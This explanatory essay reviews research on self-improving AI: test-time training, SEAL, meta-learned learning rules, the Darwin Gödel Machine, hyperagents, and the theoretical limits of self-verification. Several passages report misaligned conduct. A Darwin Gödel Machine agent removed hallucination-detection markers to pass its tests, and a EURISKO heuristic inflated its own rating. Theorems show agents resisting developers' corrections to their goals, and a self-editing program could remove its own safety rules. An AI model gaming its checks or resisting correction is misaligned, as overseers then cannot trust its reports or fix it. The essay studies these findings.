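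Other methods limit which weights can change. Some penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Others leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large table of memory slots and updated only the few slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. After models were taught new facts, their scores on an older set of questions fell by 89% with ordinary training, by 71% with an adapter, and by 11% with the selective method, although they learned about as much with each. Still, a system that lost even a few per cent of its older skills with each batch of lessons would not keep them for years.

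### Training on the test

Researchers have also tried test-time training, in which the model adjusts its weights to each problem before answering. Niu and colleagues trace this approach to Yu Sun and colleagues, whose image classifier trained on each photograph before classifying it. One training task was to rotate the photograph and predict the rotation, which requires no human labels. Later methods adjust anything from a few scaling factors to all of the weights.

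Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT applied the idea to ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. For each puzzle, their system went through these steps:

1. It hid one of the solved examples and treated it as a question, with the remaining examples as clues. Three examples make three practice puzzles.
2. It rotated, mirrored and recoloured these to make many more. Rotations and reflections alone turn three puzzles into 24.
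3. It trained a small adapter on them.
4. It answered the real question and then discarded the adapter.

Training at test time raised accuracy to as much as six times that of the same models without it. A model with eight billion weights reached 53% on the public evaluation puzzles. MindsAI, which had the highest score in the 2024 competition at 55.5%, also trained its model at test time.

Changing a small model's weights can let it solve a new puzzle it would otherwise fail. But the much larger o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 without such training, and frozen models now lead on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is uneven because competition entries have to run on limited hardware. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative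 gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal credits the year's progress partly to adaptation at test time. Changing the weights looks like an efficient way for a small system to master something new, but not the only way.

Weight updates also don't guarantee that a system will retain what it learns. Akyürek and colleagues' system discarded its adapter after each puzzle, so it lost its gains as completely as a frozen model does when its input is cleared.

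### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT aimed for more lasting change in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). In their method, SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes its own training data, called a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. Ordinary training software then uses the self-edit to adjust the weights of a copy of the model, and the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If its answers improve, the researchers train the original model to write more self-edits of that kind.

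| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, since a network that can reproduce a text may still fail to use the information in it. Restating the facts in several ways helped much more. After two rounds of SEAL, a model with seven billion weights wrote notes for itself that worked as well as notes written by the far larger GPT-4.1.

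In another experiment, a model with one billion weights chose its own practice data and training settings for simple ARC puzzles. It solved none from the examples alone, 20% using choices it made before SEAL training, and 72.5% using choices it made afterward. This result is less secure because the test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that a good choice of settings could solve.

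SEAL did not prevent forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse. Testing a single self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds because it required a round of training, so a large model that had to learn all day would need a lot of computing time.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model with three billion weights that trains on a long input as it reads, updating some of its weights to store the gist. The model predicted text about as well as one that could look back at every word, and it ran 2.7 times as fast on an input of 128,000 tokens. However, it was much worse at finding one exact detail buried in the text. Updating weights seems to preserve the gist better than the details, so a system that has to remember both may also need a full record of the text.

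In late 2026, users of the leading models still received improvements mainly as new releases. ARC Prize's list includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2, all dated between early July and mid-November. A company that trains a new version every couple of months can mix old data with new and test the result before anyone relies on it. This makes it matter less that a model cannot learn while in use, but it still cannot learn one customer's business overnight.

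### Getting better at learning

A system could remember every game it had played and still take just as long to learn the next one. By the end of Harlow's experiment, in contrast, his monkeys could solve a problem with new objects after one trial. A similar test for AI would give a system a long series of unfamiliar games and let it keep whatever memory it has. The invented results below show how many actions three systems might need.

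| System | First new game | The same game after 100 others | 101st new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts every game afresh | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Saves notes about each game | 200 | 60 | 200 |
| Changes its weights, but forgets particular games | 200 | 120 | 120 |

The system that keeps notes remembers the first game but doesn't learn a new one any faster. The system that changes its weights has forgotten the first game and must relearn it, but it now learns any game faster. ARC-AGI-3 measures only the first column, and Astra does better there than most people.

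A model with frozen weights could still succeed in the other columns. It could save general advice, such as to try every button once before making a plan, and use it in games it has never seen. Its scaffold could also keep the maze solver the model wrote for one game and offer it in the next. Since the ARC harnesses clear the model's notes between games, the published scores don't measure how much this would help.

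SEAL gives some evidence that a model can get better at learning through its weights, because the model learned more from the self-edits it wrote after training than from those it wrote before. Tandon and colleagues also chose their model's starting weights so that it would learn well from what it read. In both cases, people designed the outer loop that produced the improvement, and the model could not edit it.

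## Whether an editable improvement procedure beats a fixed one

SEAL could not edit its own outer loop, and a system that could might improve faster. In the experiments so far, agents with an editable improvement procedure have done much better than agents with a crude fixed one, but nobody has shown that they beat a fixed procedure carefully designed for the job. In video games, learned rules have beaten hand-designed ones, but the outer loop that produced the learned rules was itself fixed.

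### Two nested loops

Researchers usually describe meta-learning as two nested loops. The inner loop learns a task, and the outer loop adjusts the rule by which the inner loop learns:

inner loop: new *w* = *w* + U(*w*, experience; *η*)

outer loop: new *η* = *η* + *β* × (the rate at which performance after learning rises with *η*)

- *w* is whatever the learner changes while it works on a task, such as a network's weights.
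- U is the learning rule, which turns experience into a change in *w*.
- *η* stands for the numbers that determine how the learning rule behaves.
- *β* is the size of the outer loop's steps.

The temperature tracker has this form if a program tunes *a*. Suppose it begins each new tank with an estimate of 0, the true temperature has an average squared distance of 4 from that, and the tracker gets one reading with a noise variance of 1. After the inner loop's single update, the expected squared error is

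(1 − *a*)² × 4 + *a*²

With *a* = 0.1, the error is 3.25 and falls at a rate of 7 per unit as *a* increases. If *β* is 0.05, the outer loop raises *a* by 0.35, to 0.45, and the error on the next tank drops to 1.41. The next step raises *a* to 0.625 and lowers the error to 0.95. Further steps approach the best value, *a* = 0.8, where the error is 0.80. The estimate changes within a tank and *a* changes between tanks, but the formula for changing *a*, including the value of *β*, stays fixed.

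Outer loops differ in how much they can adjust. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes a version in which the outer loop sets only the learner's starting weights, and the inner loop updates them by a standard formula. Other outer loops adjust more by searching for the whole update formula.

### A learning rule that no person designed

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. Most hand-designed rules have the agent predict something useful, such as the total reward it can expect after an action, and then favour actions with better predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a forerunner from 2020, introduced a way to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. A Google DeepMind group reported a much larger search in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and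 colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain how it works:

1. The researchers replace the usual formula with a neural network, the meta-network. Its weights start out random, so at first the agents learn by a random rule.
2. A large population of agents plays different games, and every agent learns by the same meta-network. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
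3. The software estimates how well the agents perform, calculates which changes to the meta-network would have made them perform better, and makes those changes.
4. After many repetitions, the researchers use the finished meta-network to train new agents.

The first rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than the earlier hand-designed rules. This mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that a few extreme games cannot dominate.

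Since the outer loop had optimised the rule for these games, its results on other games are better evidence. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on several sets of games not used in the search, including the dungeon game NetHack, and report that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones. The rules also worked for agents with more weights and more training data than those in the search. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a wider range of environments and performed better.

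These results are good evidence that human designers have not found the best learning rules. They are weaker evidence that a system should revise its rule while in use, because the new agents all learn through a meta-network that no longer changes. People also designed the outer loop, and they may not have chosen the best method there either. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such rules.

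### EURISKO and STOP

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from around 1980, is the best-known early program that edited its own methods. It searched for new ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored the heuristics in the same format as the ideas, so one heuristic could modify another. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller, and it won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat guided the search by hand and claimed about 60% of the credit for the win, so nobody can tell how much the editable heuristics contributed. One heuristic got a high rating by adding its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

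EURISKO had to change its heuristics without any general ability to write programs. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) gives that job to a language model. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way to score it, and asks the model for better versions. STOP then applies the improver to itself:

I*ₜ* = I*ₜ*₋₁(û, I*ₜ*₋₁, L)

Here *Iₜ* is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* measures how much an improver helps on other tasks. In the first round, the original improver searches for a version of itself that would produce better solutions to those tasks. The language model's weights stay fixed.

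This method assumes that a program that is good at improving other programs will also be good at improving itself, and that the best choice in one round will lead to good results over many rounds. The second assumption can fail if a change brings a quick gain but leaves code that is harder to edit. The researchers found that the model proposed fewer useful changes when they replaced the score's source code with an English description.

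### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both assumptions also matter for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, guard against short-sighted choices by keeping old versions. The process goes as follows:

1. The archive, a library of agents, starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.
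2. A fixed rule selects a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
3. A fixed prompt asks a language model to study one of the parent's attempts at a task and describe a general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The software tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

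The agents can change their tools, prompts and way of working, but not the language model's weights, the tests, the selection rule or the prompt in step 3. Over 80 rounds, they learned, for example, to edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to try several solutions and choose the best. Their success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages.

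Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with one component missing. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, collect the results.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Complete system | 50% | 38% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

When later agents could do the editing, the system scored about 10 points higher than when the original agent made every change. Removing the archive lowered the score by much more, 27 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot. Without it, the system had to build on the most recent working agent, however poor. In the run that reached 50%, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

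The advantage of an editable modifier is less certain than the table suggests. On Polyglot it is five tasks out of 50. The search also uses those 50 tasks to pick the best of many agents, which favours agents that scored well by luck. The winning agent's score fell from 38% on those tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The gains do not depend entirely on one model or set of tasks. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself.

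A high-scoring agent will not necessarily have good descendants. Li and colleagues mention two agents that tried to add much the same editing feature, after which one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be.

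### How hyperagents differ

The prompt in step 3 is written for coding. It gives the model the agent's code, a record of the agent's attempt, its solution and the official tests, and has the model describe the improvement as a bug report. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues remove this prompt. The meta agent, which proposes changes, starts with the instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It can see past results and the number of rounds left, and it can rewrite both itself and the part that does the tasks.

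Hyperagents keep the archive. To choose parents, the software gives each agent a weight and then selects agents with probabilities in proportion to their weights:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1/(1 + children)

The midpoint is the average score of the three best agents, and only children that run count. For example, if an archive holds four agents and the best three average 0.60, the midpoint is 0.60.

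| Agent | Score | Children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 4 | 21% |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 37% |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 39% |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 3% |

C is the most likely parent although two agents score higher, because the system has not yet tried to build on it.

A hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and how many times it calls the language model. It cannot edit the tasks, the number of rounds, the model's weights or the evaluator, and in the main experiments it cannot edit the selection rule either. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems "fully open-ended", which is too strong for a system that cannot change its evaluator.

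### What hyperagents gained

Zhang and colleagues gave the hyperagents two tasks in the same runs. One was to read a research paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. The other was to write a reward function, a program that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour so the robot can learn from the score. The hyperagents practised writing rewards for walking forward and were tested on writing one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives the median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

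| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improvement procedure held fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
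| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement in reviewing. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. A program that accepted every paper would score about 0.5, since at one point a hyperagent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. The hyperagents improved on that baseline by about 0.2.

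The fixed procedure's score of 0.0 has the same cause. In at least three of its five runs, the original meta agent failed to produce a reviewer that gave usable answers within 100 rounds. An engineer could have fixed the format in a few minutes. This comparison shows that hyperagents can recover from a poor start, but not how they would perform against a competent fixed procedure.

The robot results are better evidence. The fixed procedure improved the agent there, but the hyperagents scored higher, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The hyperagents also found a better kind of solution. Directly rewarding height makes the robot stand still as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote ones that made it stand.

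That customised version is the most important competitor, because people rewrote its fixed prompt to suit the new tasks. The hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and with only five pairs of runs, the exact form of that test can't give a p-value below 0.031 (one-sided) or 0.0625 (two-sided), even if one method scores higher in every pair.

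The editable procedure had no clear advantage in coding, the task the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt was written for. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Hyperagents did almost as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine without such a prompt, so an editable procedure may be most useful when nobody has designed a good fixed one.

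### Moving the improvement procedure to mathematics

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving programs in general. From each earlier run, they took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations and gave it a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze its meta agent, so for 50 rounds the meta agent could change the grader but not itself. They also transferred the hyperagent's two halves to the new job separately.

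| What they moved from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The part that does the tasks | 0.100 |
| The part that proposes changes | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

All five runs with the transferred meta agent alone gained between 0.55 and 0.66. This is the strongest result in the study, because the first and third rows differ only in the procedure that proposes changes. Meta agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same test.

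In the earlier runs, hyperagents had written themselves software for recording scores and a memory for lessons. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that a reviewer with 63% accuracy was too harsh and recommended combining its critical reasoning with the better balance of another version. Recording scores and lessons would be useful in almost any project. But the starting grader scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the gain may come from knowing how to fix the format.

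The improvement procedure was frozen during this test but still raised the grader to 0.630 in 50 rounds, which is some evidence against the view that the procedure must keep changing. When Zhang and colleagues instead let hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those that started from the transferred version reached 0.640 and those that started from the original reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Editing may therefore be a good way to find an improvement procedure, even if further editing adds little once a system has a good one. The task may also have had little room left for improvement, since an expert-designed grader scored 0.670.

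In a smaller experiment, hyperagents could also edit the rule for choosing parents, which was initially random. In every run they reinvented a well-known method that gives a bonus to options the system has rarely tried. Their average score over the two original tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for a hand-designed rule. These differences were not significant either, and they are no evidence that the editable rule was better than the hand-designed one.

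Zhang and colleagues list further limits. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and tests never changed. They also compared methods by number of rounds, but a hyperagent can rewrite itself to call the language model more often in each round, so some of its advantage might come from using more computation.

### Revising how a large model is trained

None of these code-editing agents changed a model's weights. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that did, by running the later training of a model with 30 billion weights that had to solve logic puzzles in a public competition. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same model and training code. One left the training unchanged to show how much results vary by chance, and the others each tried a different change, such as a new mix of data.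 A collector agent then summarised the results in a report, and a separate meta agent used it to rewrite the search policy, the instructions for the next round.

| Round | Internal test score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model came eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. By the third round, the agents had raised the internal score greatly, mainly by training the model on equation puzzles, but the competition score had barely moved. The meta agent's instructions then changed from raising the internal score to trying changes that might lower it but raise the competition score. The system had revised how it searched for improvements, which Shi and colleagues regard as a discovery.

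The change of policy was a sensible application of basic instructions that people had written and the meta agent could not edit. Those instructions already stated that the competition score was decisive and that a gap between the two scores was useful information. The round after the change gained 0.01, the same as the round before it.

Shi and colleagues ran the whole process once and did not run a version with a fixed search policy, so nobody knows whether a fixed policy would also have reached 0.86. The same kind of agent did the research in every round, so training a better puzzle-solver did not produce a better researcher, and the process was not fully recursive. Shi and colleagues also found that keeping more of the system fixed helped. An earlier design, in which specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work, failed because accidental differences accumulated along with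 the intended changes. They have also run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but without human results for comparison.

### What a decisive comparison would hold equal

A decisive experiment would compare an editable improvement procedure with the best fixed one that people could build, and hold these things equal:

- **The starting agent and language model.** The agent should already give its answers in the right format, so that neither side gets credit for a trivial repair.
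- **The total cost.** Both sides should have the same budget of computation, since a round can be cheap for one and expensive for the other.
- **The feedback.** Both should see the same data and practice scores, and the final tests should use tasks that neither has seen.
- **The human effort.** If engineers spend a month designing the editable system, they should spend a month on the fixed one.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a comparison that meets some of these conditions. It compares a fixed way of observing a model's training with an adaptive one. Both start from the same data and training recipe, and Claude Opus 4.8 runs the agent in both. However, only the observation is adaptive, so the comparison would leave most of the improvement procedure untested.

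The experiment would also need a third group, in which a system edits its improvement procedure for a while, until the researchers freeze it. If this group did as well as the one that kept editing, the advantage would come from finding a good procedure, and a fixed one would be enough from then on. To test continued editing fairly, the researchers would have to introduce new kinds of task after the freeze, including some that the frozen procedure suited poorly.

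Such an experiment would take a lot of compute. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08 and the editable procedure's true advantage is 0.05, researchers would need about 40 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage at the usual 5% significance level. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one 100-round run on the paper and robot tasks takes about 84 million tokens, so comparing two methods would take nearly 7 billion.

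## Whether a system can tell that a change to itself is an improvement

A system that edits itself gets better only if it keeps good edits and rejects bad ones, and it may have to tell them apart very accurately. Suppose 10% of the edits it proposes would raise its score by one point and the other 90% would lower it by one point. If it classifies 80% of each kind correctly, it keeps 8 good edits and 18 bad ones out of every 100, and its score falls by 10 points. It has to classify at least 90% of each kind correctly to keep its score from falling.

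The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents relied on tests that people had chosen. Designers could get more certainty by making the system prove that each edit helps, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must. Or they could give the system more freedom by letting it edit the tests too.

### Proving that an edit helps

Some edits are easy to justify by proof. If a program replaces its routine for sorting names with a faster one, a short proof may show that both routines always return the same list. But most useful edits cannot easily be justified this way. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, learned to try several solutions to a bug and choose the best. Whether this helps depends on which bugs people report and how the language model responds to them, and nobody has axioms that describe either.

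There is also a general limit: no checker can always tell whether a new version of a program will do its job. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) derive this from Rice's theorem in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a new version that first runs P and then does the job perfectly. This version does the job only if P eventually stops, so the checker could tell which programs stop. Turing proved that no general method can do that.

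This theorem applies to checkers that must be right about every possible program. A real checker can approve the edits it can verify and reject the rest. It can also run the new version and test only its first million steps. That test always finishes, but it would miss a fault that appears later, such as a slow memory leak.

### Löb's obstacle

A system that requires proof faces another problem when it tries to build a successor that can prove as much as it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that any formal system that includes arithmetic and can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" can also prove P.

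An agent that may act only after proving that the action is safe might plan to hand control to a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule.

1. The agent knows that its successor will take an action only after proving the action safe.
2. Before handing over, the agent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. It therefore needs the step "if our axioms prove that this action is safe, then it is safe".
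4. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that step for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

The agent would have to check all its successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. A consistent system also cannot prove that all its own theorems are true. If it could, it could prove that if "0 = 1" is a theorem, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1.

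An agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, which the agent can prove trustworthy. But each later successor must have weaker axioms than the one before. If the axioms come in ten levels of strength, an agent that starts at the top can have only nine successors.

Other designs allow an endless series of versions, each trusting the next. As Perrier notes, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found in 2014 that such agents can fall into a "procrastination paradox". Suppose the goal is to press a button eventually. Each version can prove that a later one will press it, so each leaves it to its successor and no version ever presses it.

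A third approach uses probability instead of certainty. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that can hold nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Jiang Zhang and colleagues (not the group that developed hyperagents) consider this a partial solution. In their own design, a system needs to trust its successor only approximately and over a limited number of steps.

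Löb's obstacle applies to idealised agents that accept only what they can prove. It does not stop the Darwin Gödel Machine, which does not require proofs. People also rely on arithmetic without a proof within arithmetic that it is consistent.

### Luck in the tests

A test uses a sample of tasks, and a version can do well on a sample by luck. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.30 and the test has 50 tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, is

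√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) = 0.065

Suppose the agent makes 20 edited versions of itself, and none of the edits has any effect. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or about 0.30 + 1.87 × 0.065 = 0.42. Anyone who saw the score rise from 0.30 to 0.42 would probably think the editing had worked.

The table gives the expected best score when every version has a true rate of 0.30.

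| Versions tested | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

A lucky score can also cause the system to reject a real improvement. If the system treats 0.42 as the score to beat, a better version with a true rate of 0.35 will beat it on 50 tasks only about one time in eight.

The usual remedy is to test on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search. On 50 new tasks, the lucky winner's expected score is 0.30 again. Selection by luck would also produce a drop like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot score on the full benchmark.

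A held-out test gives an unbiased score only if it isn't used to choose between versions. If the system runs 20 searches and picks the winner with the best held-out score, luck inflates that score as well. A system that improves itself for years would therefore need a steady supply of new tasks, and many of them to detect small gains. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 0.30 to 0.35 at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 1,400 tasks for each version, if they test the two versions on separate tasks.

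Even careful testers will accept some bad edits, so developers also use rollback: they keep earlier versions and restore one if a later edit proves harmful. This makes it less risky to accept an edit on weak evidence, but someone still has to notice the harm. Rollback also cannot recall an email that the agent has sent. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the source of an unsafe habit may leave its effects elsewhere. If developers have trained a second model on an agent's work, restoring an earlier version of the agent does not change that model. Developers therefore need records of which later changes came from which earlier ones.

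### Cheating and self-judgement

An edit can also raise the score by exploiting the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers found an agent doing this. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that the agent removed the markers meant to detect its hallucinations, or made-up statements. New tasks would not expose this, because the markers would be missing there too.

A system's own opinion of a change cannot reliably replace a test. Jiang Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Huang and colleagues in which language models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning errors and often did worse after revising their answers. Models have improved a lot since then, so the problem may now be smaller.

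### Edits that destroy the ability to generalise

An edit can improve a system's results now but make it worse at learning later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this conflict the utility-learning tension. It arises when a system keeps widening the range of rules it can consider, until it no longer has enough data to tell a good rule from one that fits by accident.

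They measure this range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that rules in the range can label in every possible way. One of their examples is a program that labels points on a line by whether a formula is positive or negative there. A formula of degree *d*, whose highest power is *x* to the *d*, can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points. Suppose the program has 20 labelled points and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit. By degree 19 it can fit all 20 labels perfectly, even if they came from coin tosses, so the perfect fit provides no evidence about the next point.

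Charles Wang and colleagues (not Pei Wang's group) prove that a self-editing system keeps the standard guarantee of learning theory if and only if the set of all the rules it could reach through its own edits has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that a limited number of examples will be enough to find a nearly best rule, whatever the source of the data.

Changing how the system searches for a rule does not affect this guarantee, as long as the new method still finds the rule that fits best. The theorem is therefore a reason to limit what the system can represent, but not to keep its learning procedure fixed.

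Charles Wang and colleagues propose that a system accept an edit only if it passes two gates:

- **Validation.** The error on separate data must fall by at least 2*ε* + *τ*, where *ε* allows for luck in the data and *τ* is the smallest real improvement worth having.
- **Capacity.** The new range of rules must lie inside a larger range that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*.

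Apart from a constant factor, *ε* is √((*K* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*), where *n* is the number of validation examples and *δ* is the acceptable chance that the allowance is too small. If *K* is 10, *δ* is 0.05 and *n* is 1,300, *ε* is about 0.1, so the error would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With 130,000 examples, a drop of 2 points plus *τ* would be enough.

The system can reuse the validation data for any number of edits because the designers fix the limits before anyone sees those data. But it will reject most small improvements and can accept only a few large ones. If its error starts at 0.40, the lowest possible error is 0.10, and *τ* is 0.05, it can accept at most six edits.

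These theorems assume an idealised learner that draws every example independently from one unchanging source, which an agent in an open world does not do. The proof that self-edits can make learnable tasks unlearnable also assumes that the system gets a bonus for greater capacity. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, since neural networks with far more weights than training examples often generalise well.

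*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training, where human corrections are also a limited set of examples. An agent with unlimited capacity might fit fifty corrections exactly and behave as before in every other situation. This is a position paper, and it would take experiments on real agents to show how large the danger is.

### Agents that can edit their own goals

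So far the standard of success has stayed the same. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined agents that can also change their utility function. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function so that every outcome counts as perfect.

Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future. A "realistic" agent uses this rule:

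value of an action = expected value of [*u*(what happens next) + *γ* × value of what the edited agent would do afterwards]

Here *u* is the agent's present utility function, which it also uses to judge later outcomes. The factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later outcomes less weight. A "hedonistic" agent instead judges later outcomes by whatever utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses *u* but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, no matter what it changes about itself.

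Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries and 5% when it no longer cares, and a win is worth 1.

| Agent | Expected value per game after the edit | Without the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.00 | 0.60 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 0.05 | 0.60 | Leaves its goal alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will only turn itself into versions that also act optimally by the original goal, because choosing a worse successor would lower the value of the choice. Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that agents would not choose to change their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues strengthened this by showing that every optimal policy avoids harmful changes, whereas Hibbard had shown only that at least one does.

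Keeping a goal is an advantage only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist developers who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function. It might also edit itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the reward it expects. This would damage its ability to learn even if its goal stayed intact.

These results are again theorems about idealised agents, which know what every edit will do. They also do not cover gradual drift through training, because Everitt and colleagues treat an ordinary learning program as following one fixed policy, even as its choices change with experience. An agent that never changes its utility function might still tamper with the chess software to make it report a win.

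In existing systems, the evaluator is often another language model, and such judges have known biases. Gong and colleagues distinguish evaluators that change from fixed ones that are biased. A fixed judge that is biased toward long answers will keep selecting them. If developers retrain the judge on the answers it selected, they may strengthen the bias, and the new judge will be even less likely to reveal it. A separate test that the system cannot influence could still reveal the bias.

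Jiang Zhang and colleagues prove that if a program can edit all of its own source code, it can remove any safety rule in that code, because it can also edit whatever protects the rule. Developers would have to enforce the rule from somewhere the program cannot write to, such as a separate computer. The proof shows only that a series of edits could remove the rule, not that the program is likely to make them.

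### Whether something must stay fixed

Perrier argues that a system remains the same system through a modification only if part of it is left unmodified. A similar argument applies to improvement. Suppose a program replaces version A with B because B is faster. It then changes its evaluator to reward accuracy and replaces B with C. Finally, it changes the evaluator to reward short answers and replaces C with A. Each replacement was an improvement by the standard used at the time, but the program is now running the version it started with.

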